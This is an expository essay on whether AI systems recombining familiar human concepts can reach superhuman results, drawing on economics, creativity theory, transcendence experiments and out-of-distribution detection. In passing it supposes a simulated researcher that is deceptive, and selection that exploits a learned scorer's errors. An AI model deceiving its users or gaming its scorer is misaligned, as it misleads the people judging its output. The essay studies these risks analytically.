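# Can recombining familiar human ideas produce superhuman results?

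## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Recombination means making something new from familiar parts, such as by applying a known technique to an old problem, joining two established facts in one argument, or assembling a machine from stock components. Much human invention fits this description. In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is more specifically that an AI using only human concepts and reasoning steps might still reach results that no human has reached, because nobody had combined those concepts and steps in that way. If every piece is familiar, people might also still be able to tell whether the result is any good.

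### Generative models and the scorers that steer them

A generative model is a program that learns the distribution of its training data and produces new samples from it. A language model is trained on text and represents the distribution as the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a text gives the model's probability for the whole text. Material is in-distribution if similar material is common enough in the training data for the model to predict or judge it reliably.

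Sampled without modification, such a model produces likely text, which isn't necessarily good text. Given a description of a man who wants a great many paperclips, it continues with him going to a shop, as most people would, rather than planning to turn the planet into a paperclip factory. This reassures people who worry about AI, but people who hope AI will produce great science have more mixed feelings about it.

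Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a model beyond likely outputs. It makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, rather than when they match examples. The results depend heavily on the source of the score. In chess or formal mathematics, the score can come from an exact checker, a procedure that decides correctness by rule. No such procedure exists for research proposals, so developers fall back on a learned scorer, a model trained on human judgments to rate outputs. The "reward model" used to train chatbots is one example.

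Learned scorers are least reliable on outputs unlike those that people rated, and optimizing for their scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a model produces 1,000 equally good outputs, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve around zero. The top-scoring output is then the one with the largest positive error, which on average is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points for familiar outputs, the scorer overrates the winner by about 0.3 points on average, which hardly matters. For unfamiliar outputs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average overrating is about 6.5 points.

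A common way to keep an AI close to human data while optimizing it is to subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant β times the divergence between the new model's distribution and the original one. Under the best trade-off between score and penalty, an output's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β). So an output that was a million times less likely than another under the original model needs a score about 13.8β higher to become equally likely. Since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, a text that joins familiar passages is improbable mainly where they meet. A new combination of familiar parts can therefore incur a fairly small penalty. But the score may be unreliable for the new combination, even if the scorer rates each part correctly.

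In 2022 several researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), among them the pseudonymous writer Janus, discussed a bolder scheme that does without the optimization. A user would give a powerful generative model of human text the opening of a document from a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher, then read what the researcher writes next. The scheme appealed to them because the model would generate likely continuations and so stay near the ordinary world. Its proponents also worried that the simulated researcher might be deceptive, or that the trained network might turn out to be an optimizer that had only behaved like a predictor.

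There is also a plainer difficulty. The training data contain no superhuman researcher, and the likeliest author of a text that purports to come from one is a human being writing fiction. So the scheme needs some account of how better-than-human content gets out of human data. Recombination is a natural candidate. (Few leading systems now fit the scheme in its pure form, since reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, add reinforcement learning on top of prediction.)

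### Three propositions

The hope that recombination is both powerful and safe runs together three propositions, which can be true or false separately:

1. *Existence*: new combinations of familiar parts include superhuman results.
2. *Assembly*: neural networks can find such combinations and put them together correctly.
3. *Judgment*: if every part of an output is in-distribution, people or learned scorers can still judge the whole.

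Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. If a historian shows that a celebrated discovery consisted entirely of ideas already in circulation, that supports Existence, or at least its human analogue. But a person assembled those ideas, and the discoverer's contemporaries may have misjudged the result for decades. If a small network correctly follows instructions whose words appeared in its training only in other arrangements, that supports Assembly. This is called compositional generalization, which means correct performance on combinations that were absent from training but whose parts were all present in it. The network's success does not support Existence if a child could follow the same instructions.

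The easiest mistake is to cite a program's success in mathematics as a reason to trust learned scorers on research strategy. When a program finds a new construction and an exact checker confirms it, the result supports Existence and Assembly in mathematics. It is not evidence about learned scorers, because none was used.

The safety case needs all three propositions. If only Judgment holds, the AI is easy to supervise but produces nothing superhuman. The worrying case is Existence and Assembly without Judgment, where the AI produces superhuman results mixed with impressive-looking failures and nobody can tell which are which. Even if all three hold, the safety case has a gap, because people can judge accurately how well something works without knowing whether it is dangerous.

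### What "superhuman" means

In the weakest sense, an output is superhuman if it is better than the work of the demonstrators, the people whose work the model learned from. A model can easily meet this standard without producing a new idea. If five amateurs each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority answer is correct about 84% of the time, so a model that learned the majority answer would outperform each of them.

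In a stronger sense, "superhuman" means better than the best living expert. Breadth of knowledge matters a lot here, because no living expert has read everything. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, pointed to models' skill at finding forgotten solutions and connecting distant fields, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted after OpenAI set up the team in October 2025. A model that finds a forgotten solution meets this standard because it has outdone every specialist now working on the problem, even though a person produced the answer long ago.

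In the strongest sense, which is what the term means here without qualification, a "superhuman result" is an output better than any human has produced. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture by an internal OpenAI model in 2026 is a candidate. A result that no human has produced may still be within human ability, since some problems stay open because few people have tried them. A new and correct result also isn't necessarily better than what humans have produced. For example, the sum of two forty-digit numbers that nobody has added before is of no interest to anyone.

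That second caution is harder to act on than it sounds. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a commentary of 10 June 2025 from the American research institute, grants that it is easy to produce a correct new finding by chaining several well-known facts together in a simple argument. Producing an interesting and important one is harder, and researchers' views on what qualifies depend partly on taste and fashion. The commentary predicts a long "messy middle ground" in which some experts call an AI's output groundbreaking and others call it obvious. It treats pure mathematics as a partial exception, because a computer can verify a proof. Verification establishes that a theorem is true, but people still have to compare it with what humans have done to judge whether it is superhuman in the strongest sense.

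### The problem of grain

The discussion so far has relied on the word "part", which means a concept, technique or reasoning step from which a larger output is built. We can divide an output into larger or smaller parts, and the size we choose is its grain. The choice of grain can settle the question before anyone examines the evidence.

The following proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is essentially Leonhard Euler's from 1737. Suppose there are only finitely many. For each prime p, the series 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … adds up to 1/(1 − 1/p), which is finite. We multiply these series together, one for each prime. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the expanded product contains 1/n exactly once for every whole number n. The product therefore equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound. But a product of finitely many finite numbers is finite,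 so there must be infinitely many primes.

If the familiar parts are symbols or logical axioms, the claim is true but uninformative. This proof recombines old letters, digits and signs, but so does every other proof, including the wrong ones. Similarly, all the theorems of a formal theory follow from the same axioms by the same rules, so every future theorem of the theory is a recombination too.

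Broken down into facts and techniques, the proof has a handful of parts. The main ones are the formula for a geometric series, the unbounded growth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … (which Nicole Oresme had proved in the fourteenth century), and the unique factorization of whole numbers. Mathematicians of Euler's day knew all of them well, but combining them in one argument was new. This is compositional novelty, a new combination of familiar parts, and at this level of detail the claim has some content.

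The verdict changes again at the grain of whole theories. A list of the mathematical theories of 1737 would have included the arithmetic of whole numbers and the theory of infinite series, but not the study of primes by means of infinite series, which later became its own field, analytic number theory. At this grain, Euler's proof therefore counts as a new concept, meaning an idea that cannot be stated, at the chosen grain, in the vocabulary available before it.

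The same short proof can therefore count as trivial, as a good example of recombination, or as something recombination supposedly cannot produce, depending on the grain, or how finely ideas are divided. People can choose a finer grain to make recombination look powerful or a coarser one to make it look weak. Fixing the grain before looking at the result prevents this.

The claim is interesting only if Existence and Judgment both hold at the same grain. A finer grain makes Existence easier to satisfy, because smaller parts combine into more things, but it makes Judgment harder, because familiarity with smaller parts is less help in evaluating the whole. For example, knowing the alphabet perfectly does not make a person any better at refereeing a proof.

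*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* fixes the grain mechanically, using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The originality of a generated text, a, is the fraction of its n-grams that never occur in the training data. The metric combines this with a task-specific quality score, b, by taking their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Gibberish with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas a text with 0.5 on both gets 0.5, so a model can't score well through strangeness or copying alone. The tests covered story completion, poetry and creative tool use, with models whose training data are open to inspection, since identifying unseen n-grams requires access to that data. The originality score is a clean measure of new wording, but it can overstate or understate the novelty of ideas, because an old idea in fresh words counts as original and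 a new argument in stock phrases does not.

The term "in-distribution" can be stretched similarly. A language model can combine attributes that never appeared together in any one training text. If "in-distribution" therefore covers anything that could be formed by recombining human writing, at any level of abstraction, it is hard to say what falls outside it. After any failure, someone can claim that the task was out of distribution, but this explains the failure only if someone could have made the claim beforehand.

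### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* (1990) describes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in a poetic image or an analogy. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities, such as a new chess opening, within a conceptual space, which is a structured way of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. Only ideas new in history are relevant to the strongest sense of "superhuman".

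The recombination claim covers more than combinational creativity, since a system that joins known proof techniques under the rules of mathematics is also exploring a space. A more serious problem is that whether an idea counts as transformational depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which he said came to him in a daydream of a snake with its tail in its mouth, is one of Boden's examples of transformation, because it opened up a chemistry of rings when chemists had thought in chains. RAND also uses it as an example of the type of conceptual discovery that its author had not yet seen from a language model in June 2025. In a more detailed description, though, Kekulé joined two familiar ideas, a chain of carbon atoms and a closed curve. Boden's terms are useful for describing cases, but anyone who applies them still has to choose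 a level of detail.

Two observers have described language models as mainly recombining existing ideas, but they disagree about how much that is worth. Jon Udell, a writer on software whom Willison (2024) quoted on 10 August, did not expect genuinely novel ideas from language models, but thought such ideas very rare anyway. He thought most creative acts recombine known ideas and methods, and that the models greatly increase people's ability to do this. The Berkeley statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, in the coverage that Slashdot excerpted, found that models "mainly combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly", and saw this as their shortcoming. Only the words "sometimes incorrectly" express a doubt about Assembly, since the rest of his criticism is about the value of recombination.

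### The dispute between Demski and Wyeth

The best-known informal argument over whether language models have had novel insights began on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth started it by claiming, in the post *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (13 February 2025), that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

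Wyeth thought that the models do more than parrot their data. He pictured the human knowledge in a model as a dense net. Nearly every question falls into a gap but close to some strand, and the model answers it by extending the reasoning of that strand. He thought the models lacked the ability to learn efficiently and continually, to restructure knowledge, and to plan over long stretches. His evidence was that they have memorized more than any person could but had not moved well ahead of people, as they should have if insight were largely a matter of joining known things.

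Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments with a secondhand story. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found nothing useful online. He asked a language model, which offered a causal explanation of the failure and suggested a modified set-up that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it was already on the internet. He searched again, now knowing exactly what to look for, and still could not find it. Demski drew what he called a weak conclusion, that language models have produced more than precisely zero novel scientific insights.

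The story is weak evidence because the chemist and the compound are unnamed, and a failed search does not prove that a text is missing from the training data. Still, Wyeth had claimed there were no such cases, and a single sound one would refute that. If the story is true, it is a small instance of Assembly with a better result than one expert had managed, which is far from the strongest sense of "superhuman".

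Another commenter objected that almost no human passes Wyeth's test either. Wyeth answered that the failure is more surprising in something that knows so much. He added that it would "completely change my mind" if a language model were the main contributor to a correct and at least somewhat novel paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics.

Demski then opened a separate thread to collect more examples, and the question began to shift. Some participants said that of course models had produced an insight somewhere, as a generator of random words eventually would, but that the important question was whether they could do it as regularly as scientists do. Demski pointed out that this was not the claim he had answered. Wyeth held that conceptual insight does not generally come from repeating small advances many times. By now the two were arguing partly about the level of detail at which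 to judge whether an idea is new. A fix for a difficult chemical synthesis combines chemical facts in a new way but involves no new concepts, so each man could accept the other's description of the case and keep his own conclusion.

Wyeth has since revised much of his position. In late 2025 he wrote that his view of language models was not holding up well and that he had underestimated reasoning models, though he still had not seen very convincing original insights from them. When OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in learning theory without assistance, he wrote that this might be the first result to meet his standard. In 2026 he conceded a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about how long a task AI systems can complete, and said he now thought it more likely than not that advanced AI would arrive very soon.

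## Theory: how much novelty a fixed stock of parts contains

Simple counting suggests that even a small stock of concepts holds far more combinations than people have examined. Five concepts can be chosen from 1,000 in about 8.25 trillion ways (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ÷ 120). Ten thousand researchers working around the clock, each considering one set a minute, would need nearly 1,600 years to consider them all. One thousand is also a small number of concepts, since the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation. By the essay's arithmetic, 266 ideas combined in groups of any size yield about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

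If anything, these numbers are too low, because the same set of concepts can be combined in many ways. Someone given a list of the main parts of Euler's proof would still need the idea of multiplying together one series for each prime, and most other ways of combining those parts don't produce a proof.

Still, the count proves little about Existence, because it doesn't measure quality. There are far more possible ten-word strings than sets of five concepts, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. If one set in a billion held a superhuman result, there would be about 8,250 such results, and someone drawing sets at random would examine a billion, on average, to find one. If the share were one in a quadrillion, there would probably be none at all. Nobody knows the share, but economists have worked out how the cost of searching affects the outcome.

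### The cost of processing ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth in which all new ideas come from old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his equations compactly. Let A(t) be the number of useful ideas at time t. These form C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 different pairs. Some pairs were already available one period earlier, so the number of new ones, which Weitzman called seed ideas, is

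H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t − 1)).

The economy produces output Y and spends a fraction s of it on research, so each seed idea receives sY/H. The probability that a seed idea turns into useful knowledge is π(sY/H). This function is zero when spending is zero, rises with spending at a constant or falling rate, and never exceeds 1. The number of useful ideas added in a period is therefore

ΔA = H × π(sY/H).

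While seed ideas are scarce, researchers can afford to investigate each of them thoroughly. The probability π is then close to its maximum and H sets the pace. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of A, growth in this phase is faster than exponential. But H soon outgrows the budget, and spending per seed idea falls towards zero, where π(x) is approximately π′(0) × x. Putting this into the equation gives

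ΔA ≈ H × π′(0) × sY/H = π′(0) × sY.

The number of candidates, H, has cancelled out, so from here on more seed ideas add nothing, and each useful idea costs 1/π′(0) on average. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of potential ideas.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with numbers. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs are good. Testing them all gives 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which give another 61. If each test costs $1 million, the 2020 US economy of $21 trillion could pay for 21 million tests a year. Testing the 1.6 million untested pairs in period 5 would take less than a tenth of the economy, but period 6 has 153 million, more than the country can afford to test.

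In Weitzman's second phase, an AI that only proposes more combinations is useless, but one that halves the cost of testing a combination doubles the rate of useful ideas. An exact checker makes part of that cost very small in formal mathematics, but in chemistry someone still has to run the reaction. A weak point of the model is its assumption that a dollar of research always buys the same chance of success. If combinations get harder to process as they pile up, growth can stop, and if they get easier, it can accelerate without limit, so the equations alone don't determine how much a fixed stock of parts will yield.

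### How good the best combination is

In Weitzman's model, an idea either works or fails. But calling a result superhuman means comparing its quality with what humans have achieved, so the spread in quality matters too. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) models growth as a search through combinations that vary in productivity. If productivity follows a bell curve and the best combination so far is one standard deviation above average, about one new combination in six beats it. When the best is five standard deviations above average, fewer than one in 3 million does. Jones shows that the number of combinations can grow fast enough to offset this increasing difficulty, leaving steady exponential growth. But he assumes that sorting through combinations takes no resources and only developing the promising ones does. If sorting also took resources, progress would slow down.

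The shape of the curve makes an enormous difference to what an exhaustive search would gain. With a bell curve, the best of a million combinations is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of all 8.25 trillion is about 7.4. Looking at eight million times as many combinations therefore improves the best one by only about half. Now suppose instead that the chance of exceeding a given value falls with the square of that value, so that a few combinations are worth vastly more than the rest. The same extra search then typically makes the best find nearly 3,000 times as valuable. (Statistics of actual papers and patents give some idea of which curve is closer to the truth.)

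### Combinations that nobody was placed to find

People might already have found the good combinations, because they don't search at random. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, wrote that useless combinations never occur to an inventor. He compared the inventor to an examiner who only sees candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

However, no one can consider a combination without knowing its parts. A person who knows 100 of the 1,000 concepts can form about 75 million sets of five, or one in 110,000 of the total. Other people add to this only to the extent that they know different concepts. If a million people each knew a random 100 concepts, at least one of them would know all five parts of almost any set. But if the concepts fell into ten fields of 100 and everybody knew exactly one field, humanity could form only about 753 million sets,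 or one in 11,000, no matter how many people there were. Real knowledge lies between these extremes. The neglected combinations should therefore mostly be those that cross fields, and a model trained on the writings of every field has no such boundary in its data.

In *Alien Recombination*, Hernandez, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) searched for neglected combinations of concepts in visual art. They described each painting in the WikiArt collection by its style and nine concepts, which an image-recognition model picked from a fixed list of common English words. They then trained two small language models, one on the concepts that occur together in single paintings (the art model) and one on the concepts that occur anywhere in the same artist's work (the artist model). The art model generated sets of concepts. The researchers ranked a set highly if the art model gave it a high probability,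 suggesting that it might make a coherent picture, and the artist model gave it a low one, suggesting that no artist had thought of it.

To measure novelty, the researchers counted how many concepts in each set were missing from the most similar painting, and how many were missing from the most similar artist's whole body of work. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choices more random, was enough to produce novelty by the first measure. Above temperature 1, 85% of the sets appeared in no single painting. But even at temperature 3, for more than half of the sets, some artist had used every concept, though perhaps never in the same painting. Ranking sets by unavailability found combinations outside every artist's repertoire much more often than raising the temperature did.

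This supports the idea that artists leave cross-repertoire combinations unexamined, but an artist's paintings are a poor guide to what the artist knows. A modern painter who has never painted an airplane or worked in a Renaissance style is still familiar with both. More importantly, the experiment measured only the pictures' novelty, using GPT-4 and an image-similarity metric, and no people rated them. The results therefore don't show superhuman performance in any of the three senses, since all three require something better, not just new.

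### Sampling pairs and filtering them

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a search with a quality filter. Like Wyeth's post, the essay starts from the apparent absence of any breakthrough by language models, though the mathematics of 2026 has since weakened that premise. Gwern's explanation is that people keep thinking when they have no task and occasionally notice a connection between two unrelated memories, whereas a model runs only when somebody prompts it.

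Gwern's remedy is a "day-dreaming loop" in which a program picks two concepts at random from a store. A language model then looks for a non-obvious link between them, prompted by questions such as whether they are analogous or solve similar problems in different fields. Another model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good results to the store, so later combinations can use them.

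Gwern argues that a search that starts with pairs of concepts can still find larger combinations, because these can grow out of successful pairs. With 1,000 concepts, a program could test all 499,500 pairs, keep the best 50, try adding each remaining concept to each of those, and repeat the last two steps until it has sets of five. That would take about 650,000 tests, compared with 8.25 trillion to test every set of five. Euler's proof could have been built this way, because the geometric series and unique factorization already give an interesting formula that connects the primes with the whole numbers. The shortcut misses any combination that is worthless until its last part is added, but Gwern suspects that such combinations may be too rare to be worth searching for.

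The search would still be expensive, because "almost all combinations are useless". Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that background search might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and also suggests that a good solution might cost about a hundred times as much per task as the model by itself. The two figures don't quite agree, and neither is based on a measurement. Limiting the search to concepts related to the user's problem would reduce the cost, but it might also exclude the distant connections the search was meant to find.

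The critic's accuracy is a bigger concern than the cost. Gwern relies on good ideas being easier to recognize than to produce, but when good ideas are very rare, even an accurate critic can still accept mostly bad ones. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is valuable, so that the 499,500 pairs include about 50 good ones, and the critic accepts 90% of good pairs and only 1% of bad ones. It then accepts 45 good pairs and about 5,000 bad ones, so more than 99% of what enters the store is worthless, and the loop builds on it. Gwern mentions the danger briefly, calling the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asking whether results need outside review before the system saves them. The loop aims at superhuman results in the strongest sense, but the essay reports no trial of it.

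### Outperforming the people a model imitates

A model can also surpass the people it learned from without finding any new combination. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study a model that learns from k experts, each of whom gives output y to input x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If every expert contributes equally, a model that imitates the data perfectly learns their average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)].

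Each output earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward of f over a set of test inputs. Transcendence means the model's average reward is higher than the best expert's. Sampling faithfully from f̄ can never achieve this, because it is equivalent to picking an expert at random each time. The model's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest.

Lowering the temperature changes this, because near zero the model almost always gives its most probable output, which works like a majority vote among the experts. Suppose a test is half law and half medicine, with four options per question. A lawyer is always right about law and guesses about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse, so each scores 62.5%. On every question, the faithful model gives the right answer with probability 62.5% and each wrong answer with probability 12.5%, so at low temperature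 it scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works whenever experts are perfect in their own areas and guess uniformly elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two areas. It also works for a single expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random.

In general, low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence if and only if the most probable answers receive a higher average reward than the best expert's answers. Shared errors can prevent this. If two out of three people hold the same misconception, the model gives the wrong answer two-thirds of the time under faithful sampling and every time at low temperature.

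Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points for the model limited to 1000-rated players, but by more than 5 in some positions.

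The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The researchers found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

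These results are superhuman only in the weakest sense, that the model outperforms its demonstrators. A rating of 1500 is far below that of a good human player, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The low temperature they needed to get reliable moves may even work against recombination. If forty experts in a hundred would play a solid move, three see a brilliant one, and the rest scatter their choices, the model at low temperature plays the solid move every time. Hernandez and colleagues had to raise the temperature to get unfamiliar combinations.

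### Combining what different experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate three ways a model can outperform its sources: averaging out their errors, choosing the right expert, and combining what different experts know. They tested each using text generated by simulated experts from a network of facts about people and places, all fictional so that the models could not have seen them before.

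Averaging worked as it did in the chess experiment. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent random errors about the rest, a model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

Choosing the right expert can work even if the errors are shared, because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose the lawyer writes 90% of all texts on law and the doctor 90% of those on medicine. A model that imitates them faithfully is then right 92.5% of the time, well above the 62.5% that either scores alone, without any lowering of the temperature. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence under faithful sampling requires

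E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on question x, g is the probability that a text on x comes from that expert, and E is the average over test questions. In words, the better-informed expert must also tend to be the one who writes more. In the experiments each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, and the models still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects. In breadth, such a model is better than the best expert, which is the middle sense of "superhuman". On any single question, though, some expert already knows the answer.

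Answers that no single expert could give require combining what several experts know. For instance, one expert might know who composed an anthem and another where that composer was born, but neither alone could name the birthplace of the anthem's composer. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each within one expert's field. The model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses from simple statistics of the data. Rephrasing the individual facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%, and preliminary tests suggested that larger models would gain little.

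These correct answers are new in the sense that no expert in the simulated world could have given them. Of the three routes, only this one could therefore lead to superhuman results in the strongest sense, but the answers are of little interest, like the sum of two forty-digit numbers. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate answer, such as the composer's name, before the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into choosing the right expert, because somebody in the training data could answer the question at each step.

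## Theory: whether familiar parts make a whole that can be judged

Searching for good combinations only helps if someone can tell which ones are good. The last of the three propositions, Judgment, is that people can do this whenever every part is in-distribution. Mixing bleach and ammonia is a simple counterexample. Both are ordinary cleaning products that are reasonably safe when used as instructed, but together they release toxic chloramine vapor. Someone who had learned about each product separately, and nothing about mixtures, would see nothing wrong with combining them.

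Manufacturers print a warning about this mixture on the bottle, so a language model's training data probably mentions the danger many times. A new combination has no such warning, so the scorer has to base its score on something else.

### The probability of parts and of wholes

An obvious way to check whether an output is familiar is to look up how probable it is under the model. For two parts a and b, the chain rule of probability gives

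P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a),

where P(b | a) is the probability of b given a. If each part occurs in one text in 1,000 and the two are unrelated, they occur together in one text in a million. But they might also always occur together, or never. Familiar parts therefore put an upper limit on how common the combination can be, but no lower limit.

Applying the same rule to each token in turn gives the probability that a language model assigns to a whole text, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. No factor exceeds 1, so the product shrinks as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of one in eight, a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰³. Every long text is extremely improbable, including ordinary ones, so a low probability doesn't show that anything is wrong with a text.

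Dividing a text's log-probability by its length helps a little. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) study log-perplexity, which is a text's average surprise per token in bits. For a text of N tokens it equals −(1/N) × Σ log₂ pₙ, where pₙ is the probability the model gave to the nth token. They prove that for long texts generated by a model, log-perplexity converges to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens were drawn from, which is the expected surprise per token. Nearly all long outputs therefore belong to a "typical set" of texts whose average surprise is close to the expected value, and this set is a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts.

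A text that is strange throughout might fall outside the typical set, but a single strange join usually won't push it out. If the tokens in a 1,000-token text have an average surprise of 3 bits and a standard deviation of 3 bits, the total is about 3,000 bits, and chance alone moves it by about 95 bits (3 × √1,000) in either direction. A join with a one-in-a-million probability under the model adds only 20 bits. Checking the tokens one at a time would reveal the join, but it would also flag rare surnames and typing errors.

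A high probability also doesn't show that an output is normal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads. That result is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but anyone who saw it would doubt that the coin lands heads only 90% of the time. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that the typical set of a language process often excludes the most likely sequence for the same reason. It also cautions that the classical definition of this set assumes statistical properties that language models lack.

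*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses Glow, a generative model trained on small photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks. Glow assigns a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its training data, but it never generates anything that looks like a house number. Another model, trained on images of clothing, assigned a higher likelihood to an all-black image than to any other input researchers tried, and they never saw it generate one.

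Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed flagging inputs whose average log-probability is too low or too high. This caught several of the difficult cases, but on the same pair of datasets it worked far better with some types of model than with others. It also can't detect strange data whose average log-probability is about the same as that of normal data.

Even a perfect model would not solve the problem for images. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that probability densities change when the same data is described in different coordinates, such as brightness on a logarithmic scale. An image can therefore look anomalous in one description and normal in another, unless someone adds assumptions about which description matters. This argument doesn't apply directly to text, because relabeling a token leaves its probability unchanged. But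 in both cases, a scorer needs to estimate how good or dangerous something is, and probability only measures how often it occurs.

### Values with and without interactions

We can write the value of a combination as

V(a, b) = u(a) + w(b) + I(a, b),

where u(a) and w(b) are the contributions of the parts and I(a, b) is the interaction. With the overall average set to zero, u(a) is the average value of option a across all its partners, w(b) is the same for b, and I(a, b) is whatever remains. Any table of values fits this formula, so the formula by itself assumes nothing about the world. What matters is how large the interactions are. For bleach and ammonia, u and w are both positive, and I is negative and much larger.

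A plan with two slots and 1,000 options for each has a million possible pairs, so there are 2,000 part values to learn but a million interactions. Suppose the part values u and w follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.71 each, and the interactions are independent of them, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Interactions then account for half of the variance in the pairs' values.

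An additive scorer uses the exact values of u and w but ignores I. Its top-scoring pair combines the best option for each slot. The best of 1,000 options is about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so each chosen option contributes about 2.3 and the pair scores about 4.6. Because the interaction is a random draw, the pair's actual value has a mean of about 4.6, matching the score, and a standard deviation of 1.

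Suppose we replace the additive scorer with one that guesses the value of each whole pair directly. Suppose also that the million pairs have independent true values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the guesses have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of a million scores is about 4.9 times that, or 6.9. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winning score, which makes the winner's true value only about 3.4.

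Both scorers' errors have a standard deviation of 1 on a randomly chosen pair, but picking the highest scores biases only the errors of the scorer that guesses whole values. That scorer's error is part of the score, so picking the highest scores tends to select pairs it overestimated. The additive scorer's error comes from the interaction it leaves out. Picking the highest u + w doesn't favor pairs with high or low interactions, so the additive scorer's errors still average zero among the selected pairs.

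The additive scorer is more trustworthy here, but it can't find combinations whose value comes from an unusual interaction. When interactions are counted, the best of its million pairs is worth about 6.8, or 2.2 more than the pair it selects. If superhuman results consist mostly of unremarkable parts that are excellent together, an additive scorer will miss them.

Guessing whole values can still find a good pair. A pair worth 3.4 in the example is better than all but about one in 3,000. The greater danger is that a learned scorer's errors may not follow a bell curve. Suppose the scorer overrates one pair in 10,000 by an extra 10 points, perhaps because those pairs contain persuasive nonsense. About 100 of the million pairs would have this flaw, and one of them would almost certainly get the highest score, about 13.5, despite being worth only about 1.8. A search of only 100 pairs would usually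 include no flawed pairs.

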